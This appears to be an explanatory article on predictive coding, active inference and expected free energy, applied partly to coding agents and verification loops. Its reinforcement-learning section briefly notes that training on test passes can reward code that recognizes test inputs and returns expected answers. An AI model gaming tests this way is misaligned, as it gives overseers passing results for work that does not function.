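Suppose every quantity is a single number, both weights are 1, the input is 2, and r₂ is fixed at 1 for simplicity. r₁ starts at 1, the value the second layer predicts, so e₀ is 1, e₁ is 0 and E is 0.5. With λ at 0.25, r₁ moves to 1.25 and then to 1.375, halving its distance from 1.5 at every step. At 1.5, both errors are 0.5, their effects on r₁ cancel, and E is 0.25. r₁ is now halfway between the input and the prediction from above, and the remaining errors change the weights.

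The settled activity is a single best guess of the hidden state. Rao and colleagues explain that minimizing the errors finds the most probable state, whereas variational inference looks for a whole distribution. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) points out that in Rao and Ballard's model only the lowest layer's errors concern the observation. The other layers' errors concern activity inside the network.

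The model reproduced end-stopping, a puzzling effect in which many cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond the small region they cover. After training on natural images, the model's error-carrying units did the same. Lines in photographs usually continue, so the second layer, which covers a wider area, predicts a long bar well, leaving little error, but predicts a short bar badly. When Rao and Ballard switched off the feedback from the second layer, the effect largely disappeared.

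### The relation to backpropagation

Developers train nearly all neural networks by backpropagation. The algorithm compares the network's output with a target, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The change to each weight therefore depends on every layer between it and the output, which is one reason many neuroscientists doubt that brains learn this way.

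James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that predictive coding can approximate backpropagation using only the local rule. To train a classifier, they reversed the model, putting the image in place of r₂ and its label in place of x, so that predictions run from the image to the label.

In the small example, 1 is now the input and 2 is the label. An ordinary network with the same weights outputs 1, and backpropagation would change each weight by 1 (in units of η). Predictive coding changes the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.75. The two methods' weight changes become more similar if the label only nudges the output instead of replacing it. This means leaving the output free, adding β × ½(label − output)² to the energy, and dividing the resulting weight changes by β.

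| Method | Change in first weight | Change in second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| Predictive coding, output fixed at the label | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Predictive coding, β = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Predictive coding, β = 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A weak nudge barely moves the activities from where a forward pass would put them, so the errors reaching each layer are close to those backpropagation would calculate. This technique is called equilibrium propagation. Other researchers later found update schedules under which predictive coding matches backpropagation exactly, and extended the approximation to networks of any structure.

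Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, proved that in a network without nonlinearities, the energy after settling equals the ordinary squared-error loss divided by a number that depends on the weights. This result doesn't require a weak nudge. In the example, the loss is 0.5 and the number is 2, so the energy is 0.25. If the weights are suitably scaled, this number approaches 1 as the layers get wider, and the weight changes approach those of backpropagation. The relative difference shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width.

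They also found close agreement in wide nonlinear networks, including small transformers, as long as the activities seemed to have settled. But they trained each network for only 100 training steps, partly because the deepest ones needed up to 100,000 steps to settle.

The result makes it more plausible that a brain could learn as well as an artificial network, since the brain is also much wider than it is deep. It is less encouraging for engineers who hope predictive coding will learn better than backpropagation. Earlier work found that predictive coding escapes some flat regions of the loss faster, but Innocenti and his co-authors show that the regime in which this happens becomes unstable as networks grow.

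### Deeper networks

Until 2025, predictive coding networks usually performed worse with more than about seven layers. *ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the settling phase. When an error first travels back from the output, each layer multiplies it by the step size λ. With λ at 0.1, ten layers shrink the signal by a factor of ten billion. At typical step sizes, the signal becomes, within four to eight steps, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register. The early layers may then never learn, even though the activities have stopped changing and appear settled.

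Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks of up to 128 layers. They rescaled each layer's output according to the network's width and depth so that activity neither died out nor exploded. The networks were fully connected, with shortcuts around the layers, and used one settling step per hidden layer. They reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). Learning rates tuned on small networks also worked on large ones, so large networks need much less trial and error. The results show that deep training can be stable, but they don't show that the extra layers helped, because much shallower networks also do well on these datasets.

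In *Error Highways* (2026), Mohammadi and Ororbia reached the same depth on the same two datasets by adding connections that carry the output error directly to selected hidden layers. The weight changes remain local, but the errors no longer have to pass through every layer.

The problems with depth are clearer on harder images. Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* that almost all the energy stayed in the layers nearest the label. They briefly raised each layer's precision when the signal first arrived, and changed the weight update to compare the settled activity with the network's original prediction. Precision in their method follows a fixed schedule and amplifies the signal, whereas in free-energy theory it reflects how reliable a signal is.

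The largest test so far used the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network by comparing two settled states, one nudged towards the label and one nudged away from it. The table gives the share of test images for which the network's first choice was right.

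| Network | Dataset | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 10 layers, standard | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 92.2% |
| Qi and colleagues, 10 layers, modified | CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Qi and colleagues, 15 layers, standard | Tiny ImageNet | 22.9% | 53.2% |
| Qi and colleagues, 15 layers, modified | Tiny ImageNet | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Kerjan and colleagues, 10 layers | ImageNet | 66.2% | 67.7% |

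CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten categories, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 categories. The modified networks nearly match the accuracy of backpropagation but take much longer to train. On one graphics processor, Kerjan's ImageNet network took 18 days to train by predictive coding, 12 times as long as the 36 hours it took by backpropagation. A variant that needs only one settled state took 10 days and lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

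Kerjan and colleagues also report that the total energy often rose during the nudged phase. Their method requires the forces on the activities to balance, which can happen at a saddle point instead of a minimum. Saying that a network minimizes its energy can therefore be imprecise, even when the network was designed around an energy function.

Better settling procedures can reduce the computation needed for training. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) reports training up to five times faster, measured in sequential matrix multiplications, by starting the activities closer to where they will settle. The order of the updates can also affect accuracy. In *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026), a schedule that begins at the network's boundaries raised a simple network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.7% to 51.4%.

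The largest speed-up comes from Goemaere and colleagues, whose method settles up to a thousand times faster in deep networks. It adjusts the errors directly and derives the activities from them. Every step then requires a derivative through the whole network, as in backpropagation, so the method loses the locality that made predictive coding attractive as a theory of the brain. Goemaere and colleagues present it as a simulation tool and argue that a physical circuit would run the local version efficiently. No such circuit exists yet, and *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) describes a continuing debate about whether predictive coding has any computational advantage.

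### Settling at run time

Most of these classifiers pass errors between their layers only during training, so they learn by predictive coding but don't correct errors when they run. In use, they have an image but no label, and a single forward pass makes every activity equal to its prediction. All the errors are then zero, so the activities stop changing. In Rao and Ballard's model, by contrast, each new image creates errors that change the activities.

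Language models also learn from prediction error, because the loss in next-token training is the surprisal of the actual next token. Rao and colleagues call this objective a form of predictive coding, but the algorithm is different. A language model has one explicit error, at its output, which backpropagation carries through the layers during training. When the trained model receives a test result, it processes the new tokens as part of its context in another forward pass, without subtracting a forecast from the result.

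The models that Balcells and colleagues probed tracked the hidden states of random processes, updating their beliefs without any explicit error signals at run time. Predictive coding is one way to carry out inference, but a network may reach a similar posterior by another method.

Energy-based transformers, which Alexi Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, lie between the two designs. The network takes a context and a candidate prediction and assigns the pair an energy, a single number that training makes low when the two fit. To predict the next token, it starts with a random guess at the probabilities, calculates how changes to the guess would affect the energy, and adjusts the guess to lower the energy. It repeats this several times with its weights fixed, and can take more steps when a prediction is difficult.

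Like Rao and Ballard's model, such a network improves an answer at run time by descending an energy. But the energy is a learned score, not a sum of errors between layers, and the descent changes the candidate answer instead of the activity in every layer. Developers still train the network by backpropagation, which must also pass through the descent steps.

The learned energy works much like a built-in verifier, but unlike with a test suite, the network can use its gradient to find small changes that would improve the answer. A test gives the same result for two failing patches, even if one is a single character away from working.

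*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) restores run-time settling to predictive coding itself by joining the first and last hidden layers of a shallow network in a loop. A forward pass can no longer make all the errors zero, so the activities have to circulate until they are consistent with each other. Longer settling has the same effect as adding layers.

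The design was tested on hard Sudoku puzzles, each graded by the number of rounds of deduction it requires. Puzzles that needed more rounds took the network longer to settle, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A second version, with a tenth as many weights, settles repeatedly and feeds each answer into the next attempt. It solved 85.7% of the puzzles, compared with 68.2% for the larger first version. On puzzles that needed at least 15 rounds, the second version solved 45% and the first solved 18%.

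Both versions did better with many attempts. Salvatori and Forasassi swapped the digits of each puzzle in 1,024 ways, had the network solve every version, and kept the answer with the highest confidence. The share of solved puzzles rose to 99.3% for the small network and 97.2% for the large one. Choosing by confidence did almost as well as always picking a correct answer when there was one. Sudoku suits this method because the clues contain everything needed for the solution, and neither settling nor rereading can supply a missing clue.

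The circular design also works for text, at a very small scale. A language model with 8.7 million weights reached a perplexity of 12.96 on simple children's stories, compared with 13.33 for the same network trained with a standard gradient method. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so lower is better.) On Wikipedia articles, the perplexities were 110.8 and 112.6, respectively.

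### Planners and executors

Verification loops have far fewer levels than these networks. Many have only one, in which a single model does the work and reads the verifier's report. Others have two, a planner that divides the task and an executor that carries out the parts. In the online shop, the planner might tell the executor to make discount codes work in lower case, and the executor might report that forty tests passed and one failed.

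Messages pass down and up between the planner and the executor, as they do between layers in Rao and Ballard's network. But the planner's message is an instruction and doesn't predict what the executor will find. The executor's report describes the result and would be the same whatever the planner had expected. In predictive coding, the upward message is the input minus the prediction, so an input that matches the prediction exactly produces no error signal.

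A designer could get closer to this by having the planner write down the report it expects and the executor return only the differences. The executor would then leave out forty expected passes but report an unexpected failure or success. The messages would still be text, but they would carry prediction errors.

In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) proposes a more ambitious version for perception. Separate modules would handle sound, images and language, and a reasoning module would send its expectations down to them. If the reasoning module expected a certain spoken language, the audio module would favour interpretations that fit. Luthra's experiment tests a different part of the proposal, whether dividing a language model's internal features by subject makes them more stable, and does not test the predictive feedback.

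Unlike an error reported in text, a numerical error can also be divided among layers. In the small example, an error of 1 at the output became 0.5 at each layer after settling, and each layer could use its share to adjust its own weights. When the shop's test fails, the fault may lie in the plan, the edit or the test. The loop doesn't calculate how much each contributed, so the language model has to work out the cause from the report.

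An error reported in text can describe its cause. "The function crashes when the discount code is empty" gives the executor far more information about the repair than a number would. It can also lead the planner to question its own instruction, for example if nobody had decided what an empty code should do. An error in a predictive coding network can only raise or lower a unit's activity, and the network needs many small steps to reach a compromise that one sentence might settle.

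### Learning during and after a task

In predictive coding, the same errors change both the activities and the weights. During a task, a verification loop changes the agent's patch and context but not the model's weights.

A developer can later train the model on the verifier's results by reinforcement learning. In a typical method, the model attempts the same task several times, the verifier gives each attempt a reward R, and training adjusts the weights θ by

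Δθ = η(R − b)∇ ln p(y|x)

Here x is the task, y is everything the model wrote in the attempt, and ∇ ln p(y|x) is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more probable. The baseline b is often the average reward over the attempts. If nine attempts out of ten pass the tests and a pass earns 1, the baseline is 0.9. The update then multiplies the gradient for each successful attempt by 0.1, which makes it more probable, and the gradient for the failed one by −0.9, which makes it less probable. If all ten pass, the baseline is 1, so every multiplier is zero and the weights don't change.

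The baseline is in effect a forecast of the reward, so R − b is a kind of prediction error. But it measures only the error in predicting the attempt's score, not the error in predicting what the agent observed. An agent that passes as often as expected gets no training signal on average, even if it predicted none of the error messages it read.

The reward also contains much less information than a prediction error. In next-token training, the text supplies the correct next token, and the model gets a separate correction for every token in its vocabulary. The correction is one minus the assigned probability for the correct token, and the negative of the assigned probability for each of the others. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, a failed patch of 300 tokens gets a single number, which lowers the probability of all 300, including the ones that were right. Training separates the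 useful tokens from the harmful ones only over many attempts.

Training a model to predict test results doesn't reward it for making the tests pass, whereas training it to pass them rewards anything that produces a pass, including code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Rao and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning changes the generative model so that it no longer faithfully represents the data it learned from. The model may get better at writing programs while its predictions of their output stay the same or get worse.

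A developer could train on both reward and prediction error, since the record of an attempt contains the tool outputs as well as the reward. Reinforcement learning usually trains the model only on the tokens it wrote. Training it to predict the tool outputs too would add prediction error. Che and colleagues did this with their text-based game, but training on wrong outputs helped almost as much as training on the right ones.

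A model could in principle update its weights after every test instead of waiting until the task is over, but new learning tends to overwrite old. Goemaere and colleagues cite evidence that predictive coding reduces this interference, because the network first determines what its activities should be and only then changes its weights. That evidence comes from networks far smaller than the language model in a coding agent, and determining the activities first would add computation to every update.

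## Choosing what to do and what to find out

An agent with fixed weights can still learn during a task by choosing what to observe next. It might read another file, run a test or ask the user a question. In many verification loops, the designer makes this choice in advance, and the same check runs after every edit. Active inference scores acting and finding out on the same scale, so an agent can decide at each step which to do next.

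### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that has already arrived. An agent choosing an action doesn't have the observation yet, so it averages over the ones it forecasts. The expected free energy of an action a is

G(a) = E[−ln p*(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o,a) || q(s|a))]

Each E is an average over possible observations, weighted by the forecast q(o|a). The first term is the expected misfit with the prior preference p*(o), which is large when the action will probably lead to something the agent doesn't want. The second term, the epistemic value, is how far the result would move the agent's belief about the hidden state, on average. The agent chooses the action with the lowest G, so it can choose an action for its expected result alone or for the expected information alone.

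If the agent updates its beliefs exactly, the same quantity has a second form:

G(a) = KL(q(o|a) || p*(o)) + E[H(o|s)]

The first term is the risk, the divergence between what the agent forecasts and what it prefers. The second is the ambiguity. H is entropy, or average surprisal, so the ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observation would be even to someone who knew the hidden state. For example, a test that fails at random has high ambiguity.

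For longer plans, the agent scores whole sequences of actions, called policies, by adding up G over their steps. It gives policies with a lower total a higher probability. The agent doesn't need to know its own past actions to do this. In *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), simulated agents that had to infer their past actions from what they observed did about as well in two navigation tasks as agents that knew theirs.

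### Two tests for one patch

The agent gives its patch a 0.7 chance of being right and has not yet run either test. If the tests take the same resources to run and the agent has no preference between a pass and a failure, the expected misfit is the same for both, so the choice depends only on the information each test would provide. The table gives that information in bits. One bit, about 0.69 nats, settles a question with two equally likely answers.

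| Test | Uncertainty about the result | Ambiguity | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Unreliable | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The entries are rounded. The information gain is the uncertainty about the result minus the part that is noise. The agent starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the patch, and the good test removes about half of that on average, so the agent runs it first. The unreliable test's result is less predictable, but almost all of that unpredictability is noise.

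A loop with a fixed check runs the same test after every edit, however sure the agent is. After a trivial edit that is 99% likely to be right, even the good test yields only 0.03 bits of information. But a fixed check doesn't depend on the agent's own estimates. An agent that thinks its edit is 99% likely to be right, when the correct figure is 70%, would value the good test at 0.03 bits instead of 0.43 and might skip the check that would have corrected it. Agents tend to be overconfident about their patches, so designers have good reason to keep some tests compulsory and let the agent choose only the extra ones.

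A poorly chosen preference can also lead the agent to pick a useless test. Suppose the agent has a prior preference of 0.99 for seeing a test pass. The good test will fail with probability 0.275, so its expected misfit is 1.27 nats. Subtracting the 0.30 nats of information it is expected to provide gives a G of 0.97. An empty test that always passes has a G of only 0.01, so the agent would run that one and learn nothing. The designer could avoid this by having the agent prefer that the shop work for its customers, with no preference about test results.

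### Where the information term comes from

Friston and his collaborators usually defend expected free energy with an argument by contradiction. According to the free-energy principle, everything in an organism changes so as to minimize free energy, including whatever selects its actions. If an organism did not expect its actions to minimize free energy, it would choose actions that failed to do so, contradicting the principle. Because the organism cannot know future observations, it has to minimize an expected value.

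Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) object in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that this argument doesn't determine which quantity to minimize. They consider the most natural candidate to be variational free energy averaged over the forecast observations. If the agent's beliefs are exact, this average equals the expected misfit. Getting from there to expected free energy requires subtracting the information gain, so they conclude that the information-gain term is "present by construction".

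They argue that their candidate even discourages exploration. Like variational free energy, it is the sum of inaccuracy and complexity, and the complexity of a future belief is the information gain. Minimizing the candidate therefore penalizes an agent for changing its beliefs. In the patch example, if the agent's model has no built-in preferences, the candidate equals the uncertainty about the result, which is 0.85 bits for the good test, 1.00 for the unreliable one and zero for the empty one, so the agent would run the empty test again.

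Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, so reducing it limits how high surprisal can be. Expected free energy, by contrast, is normally lower than the expected misfit because it subtracts expected information gain, which cannot be negative. An agent can therefore reduce expected free energy by gathering information, even if the expected misfit stays the same or gets worse.

Millidge and colleagues propose another objective, the divergence between the futures an agent predicts and the futures it prefers. It includes the same information gain and becomes variational free energy once an observation arrives, so one formula covers both perception and planning. But it has no penalty for ambiguity. They see this as a further incentive to explore, and it is, but in the patch example it leads the agent to run the unreliable test. If the agent has no preference between passing and failing,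 its target is an even split, and the unreliable test's predicted results are closer to that.

A more recent derivation, Kenny's *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2026), does not use expected free energy. The agent has a hidden Markov model whose states include the agent's own actions. It infers future states and observations, as hidden variables, together with the present state by minimizing a single divergence between its beliefs and the model. For perception, this divergence is the variational free energy. For action, it differs from a form of expected free energy by one term, which depends on how spread out the predictions are. Kenny notes that the literature has not used that form of expected free energy. He also separates active inference from the free-energy principle, which in his reading does not specify a precise objective for action.

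As Millidge and his co-authors say, none of this counts against using expected free energy. They also leave open the possibility that the continuous-time version of the theory provides a deeper justification. But in the discrete models that engineers use, the information term is an assumption, so whether an agent seeks information is not evidence for or against the free-energy principle.

### When another look is worth its cost

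*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) applies the formula to the common problem of a user leaving out a constraint or preference. The agent must then either assume something or use tokens to find out. The hidden state is whatever the agent needs to know, such as the user's intent. The agent can commit to an answer or take an action that mainly changes what it knows, such as asking a question or retrieving a document.

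They describe the decision as two nested optimizations. The inner one takes an action and finds, for each possible result, the belief that minimizes variational free energy. The outer one uses those beliefs to compute the expected free energy of every action and picks the action with the lowest. For the good test, the inner optimization gives a probability of 0.92 that the patch is right after a pass and 0.13 after a failure. The outer one combines these into the 0.43 bits.

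The agent also has to know when to stop. If it has no preference among the possible results, Dutta and colleagues prove that an observation is worth making exactly when

I(s;o|a) > λc(a)

Here, I is the expected information gain, c(a) is the time or other resources the action uses, and λ is the minimum information gain the agent requires per unit of those resources. Suppose each test takes a minute and the agent requires 0.1 bits per minute. It runs the good test and skips the unreliable one. If the patch passes, the expected gain from an independent second run is 0.18 bits, so the agent runs it. After a second pass, the patch is 98% likely to be right and the expected gain from a third run is only 0.05 bits, so the agent stops.

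Under this rule, all information about the hidden state counts equally, even if it makes no difference to what the agent does next. Dutta and his co-authors prove a second version, in which an observation is worth making if it reduces the expected loss from the final decision by more than the loss it adds. Suppose that committing a wrong patch causes ten hours of later work and rewriting a right one wastes two. If the probability that the patch is right is 0.7, committing has an expected loss of 3 hours and rewriting has one of 1.4, so without a test the agent should rewrite. With the good test, it can commit after a pass and rewrite after a failure, which lowers the expected loss to 0.67 hours. The test is therefore worth running if it takes less than about 44 minutes. The unreliable test also gives some information, but it doesn't lower the expected loss, because the agent should rewrite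 whether the patch passes or fails.

Both versions look only one step ahead, which can make an agent stop too early. Suppose a bug appears only when two settings differ, and each is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the other. Reading one setting doesn't change the probability that they differ, so its expected information gain is zero and the agent reads neither, even though reading both would show whether they differ. An agent that scores whole policies would avoid this mistake, but the number of policies grows exponentially with their length.

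### Twenty questions against a perfect player

Dutta and colleagues built a version of Twenty Questions to measure how well language models choose questions. The computer picks a hidden item from a table, and the model asks about one listed attribute at a time. All items are equally likely at the start and the answers are always true, so the exact posterior is uniform over the items that fit the answers so far. With n items left, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits.

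In one sample game with 25 places, the uncertainty starts at 4.64 bits. The model's first question is whether the place is coastal. The answer is no, which leaves nine places, or 3.17 bits. Sixteen of the 25 places are coastal, so the question has an expected information gain of 0.94 bits, close to the one-bit maximum for a yes-or-no question.

The benchmark also includes a perfect player, which finds the smallest expected number of questions for every set of items C by working backwards from the sets that need no more questions:

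Cost(C) = min [1 + (|C_yes|/|C|) × Cost(C_yes) + (|C_no|/|C|) × Cost(C_no)]

The minimum is over all questions that split the set. The 1 counts the current question, and the other terms count the questions that follow each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. A greedy player that always asks the most informative next question can need more questions than this minimum, because an even split now may leave sets that later questions divide unevenly. The exact calculation becomes impractical for large tables because the number of possible sets grows too quickly.

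Dutta and his co-authors tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4. The yes-or-no games used tables of 25 or 100 animals, cars or places. The other games used 100, 200 or 300 invented objects with eight attributes, each with up to five values. The models had no tools, so they had to keep track of the remaining items themselves. They reduced their uncertainty steadily, but at every table size they asked more questions than the perfect player.

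It is hard to say how much more, because the paper plots the results as curves and doesn't report an average gap for each model. The curves compare the models with the perfect player, not the greedy one, so they don't show how much the one-step rule would have helped. Dutta and his co-authors print prompts that list the attributes but not the table. A model with only the prompt could not work out how evenly a question splits the items, whereas the perfect player could, so some of the gap may come from missing knowledge. All seven models are also at least a generation old.

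In another experiment, GPT-4o had to write product descriptions in a hidden style. A selection rule decided which questions about tone, length and format to ask before writing. It ranked them by uncertainty per token, weighted by how much each attribute mattered. The comparison covered only 24 tasks. With no questions, one description (4.2%) passed an automatic check, at about 112 tokens per description. With up to two questions, nine (37.5%) passed, at about 219 tokens per description. The weights were necessary because the check ignored tone. A question about tone would have been as informative as the others, but it could not have helped a description pass.

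### Reinforcement learning and experimental design

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions to maximize its total reward. Dutta and colleagues do not present active inference as a rival to this. If the reward for an observation is ln p*(o) and the agent also gets a bonus equal to its expected information gain, maximizing the total is the same as minimizing expected free energy. (Their own conversion also subtracts a penalty for ambiguity. The information gain already allows for ambiguity, so this counts noise twice, although it makes no difference when answers are always true.)

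Conversely, a designer can turn any reward into a prior preference by making p*(o) proportional to the exponential of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the preference sharper and information gain a tenth as important relative to reward. The designer therefore sets the trade-off between reward and information gain by choosing how sharp the preference is, even though expected free energy gives a nat of each the same weight.

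If the agent has no preferences among observations, only the information gain remains. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this quantity in 1956 as a measure of an experiment's value, and it is the basis of Bayesian experimental design. An agent that uses expected free energy to pick questions in the guessing game is therefore doing Bayesian experimental design.

A reinforcement learner can also seek information without a bonus. If it plans several steps ahead and tracks its own uncertainty, it will run the good test because the result leads to a better decision, as in the calculation of hours above. The bonus matters when the agent can't plan that far. Millidge and his co-authors suspect that a principled account of exploration must include planning over connected steps that accounts for what the agent will learn along the way.

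Reinforcement learning has its own long history of information bonuses. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) traces how early designs rewarded an agent for surprising observations and ran into the "noisy TV problem", where the agent can get stuck watching random noise because it never stops being surprising. Later designs rewarded the agent for getting better at predicting, or for expected information gain, which is zero for pure noise. So the distinction between the good test and the unreliable one doesn't depend on Friston's theory. Active inference mainly adds a common notation that makes the belief, the preference and the value of information explicit.

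### AXIOM

The best-known recent test of active inference against reinforcement learning is AXIOM (Heins et al., 2025), a system that the company VERSES developed with university researchers to play simple arcade games. It uses no neural network. One part of its model groups the pixels on the screen into objects, and another sorts the objects into types. A third describes how the objects move, using simple patterns such as falling or bouncing. The last predicts the next pattern and reward from the player's action and what is nearby.

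AXIOM updates its beliefs after every frame. When no existing component explains what it sees, it adds a new one, and every 500 frames it looks for components to merge. If the player is punished when a ball lands in one spot at the bottom of the screen and again when it lands in another, merging lets AXIOM predict punishment when a ball lands anywhere along the bottom. To choose an action, it simulates possible futures and picks the policy with the lowest expected free energy. The information term concerns what the policy would reveal about how objects interact.

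Heins and his co-authors compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two reinforcement learning systems that learn from relatively little experience. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs for each system and for a version of AXIOM without the information term.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
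| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, some of them by a wide margin, and tied with the better of the two in two others. Its average was below both in Cross and Drive, although the paper describes it as better or on par in every game. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3, and took 18 milliseconds to update its model at each step, compared with 135 and 221.

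The information term doesn't explain this success. Removing it raised the average reward in eight of the ten games, although the difference was often within the spread between runs. Heins and his co-authors explain that the term sometimes leads AXIOM into situations that are informative but punishing. In a run of 10,000 steps, the agent may not have time to make up the reward it lost while gathering information. Removing the merging step lowered the reward sharply in some games, from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from its built-in assumptions about objects and its fast learning method, which a reinforcement learner could also use.

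The games suit those assumptions because they consist of single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and rarely interact. The team designed the games along with the agent. The rivals eventually improved in games where they had looked no better than random after 10,000 steps. DreamerV3 is also not the closest match, because it does not use uncertainty to guide its exploration. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, Pasero and Bertrand, 2025) added a reward for visiting situations where the model is uncertain and changed which past experience the system replays. The modified system learned faster than the original, especially when rewards were rare. We would learn more about active inference by comparing AXIOM with a system like this.

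There is little independent evidence of AXIOM's performance. VERSES, its developer, advertises a normalized score of 0.77 for AXIOM against 0.48 for DreamerV3 and says an independent laboratory validated the results. It hosts a validation report by the firm Soothsayer Analytics (2025), but a report that comes through the developer carries less weight than a replication by another research group. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes AXIOM more modestly, as competitive with both rivals and consistently faster at early learning.

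### Language-model agents that investigate

Language-model agents already search, open files and call tools before they answer, but it is harder to tell whether they choose these actions for the information. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) borrow a distinction from cognitive science between pragmatic actions, which advance a task, and epistemic actions, which improve the evidence for the next choice. For someone solving a Rubik's Cube, turning one face is pragmatic, while turning the whole cube to look at the back is epistemic. The same tool call can be either, so the paper proposes that agents record which decision is pending and what they expect to learn.

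For Liu and colleagues, epistemic actions include more than fetching missing facts. An agent can also rearrange evidence it already has, for example by sorting a long log by time so that the first error stands out, or create new evidence by changing one setting and running the program again. Sorting the log has an expected information gain of zero, yet it can be the most useful step available to a real model. Liu and colleagues therefore define the value of an action by how much it would improve that particular agent's next decision.

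They also point out that such a rule can only rank the actions an agent already has. If the designer offers only search, the agent will never run an experiment, even if it estimates information gain perfectly. This is a fair criticism of most worked examples of active inference, including the two tests for the patch, because someone has already listed the options. A coding agent can write a new test, and deciding which test to write is often the hard part.

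Amayuelas and colleagues set a higher standard and argue that current language-model agents mostly fail it. Sampling many varied answers, they write, changes what the model produces but not what it knows about its environment. They reserve the word "curious" for an agent that meets four conditions:

- it predicts how the environment will respond to its actions;
- its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes;
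- it chooses actions partly for the improvement it expects;
- the improvement outlasts the context window.

An agent that ran the good test for its 0.43 bits of information would meet the first three conditions. It would fail the fourth if it forgot everything at the end of the session, although nothing in expected free energy rules out forgetting. The argument is weakest on the second condition, because a model's predictions can improve as observations build up in its context, even with fixed weights. Amayuelas and his co-authors accept that this may count. Their case then rests mainly on the claim that agents fail the third condition because they choose actions to advance the task, not to learn from the results.

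A few systems do choose actions for the information they reveal. *AutoDiscovery*, as Amayuelas and his co-authors describe it, measures a language model's confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the size of the change as a reward to guide its search for further hypotheses. This reward is close to epistemic value, except that the system measures the change after the experiment instead of forecasting it. *WorldLLM* keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment works and seeks observations that they predict badly. It did better this way than when it sought the fastest improvement in its predictions, which was harder to estimate.

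One proposed test for agents whose workings nobody can inspect relies on their behaviour. The experimenter offers the agent several actions that are about equally useful for the task, sees whether it prefers the most informative one, and checks that the preference disappears after removing the signal that rewards information. No such result exists yet for ordinary coding agents, so their searching and file-reading could still be habits learned in training.

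Some decisions call for a stricter standard than a favourable balance between information and drawbacks. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) considers a user who asks an agent to cancel the reservation under a certain name. The request presupposes that there is only one, but a search finds two. The agent may cancel only if it has established which reservation fits, the user has told it, or it discloses its doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. This rule depends on which situations are compatible with what the agent has seen, not on how probable they are. Minimising expected free energy could lead to the same decision if the preference against cancelling the wrong reservation were strong enough, but an agent that was 99% sure might still go ahead. For irreversible actions, a designer may prefer a rule that the agent's confidence cannot override.

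## Self-maintenance and the source of goals

Expected free energy depends on a prior preference, which a designer wrote in every example so far. Organisms have no designer, and Friston argues that their preferences follow from what they must do to keep existing. This account of preferences is the main thing the free-energy principle adds to predictive coding, which can explain how an animal recognizes snow but not why it prefers to be warm.

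### From persistence to inference

The argument starts with a system that keeps returning to a limited set of states. A model that fits the system assigns those states high probability, and therefore low surprisal. So when the system recovers from a disturbance, it moves on average towards lower surprisal.

The thing also needs a boundary. Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2020), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, define a Markov blanket as the set of states that separates the inside of a system from its surroundings, in the sense that

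p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Here η stands for the external states, μ for the internal states and b for the blanket. If you know the state of the blanket, learning the external states tells you nothing more about the internal states. A brain's blanket consists of the sensory receptors and the muscles, while a bacterium's includes the cell membrane. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, divides the blanket into sensory states, which external states affect but internal states do not, and active states, which internal states affect but external states do not. Influence therefore runs in a circle, from the outside through the senses to the inside, and back out through action.

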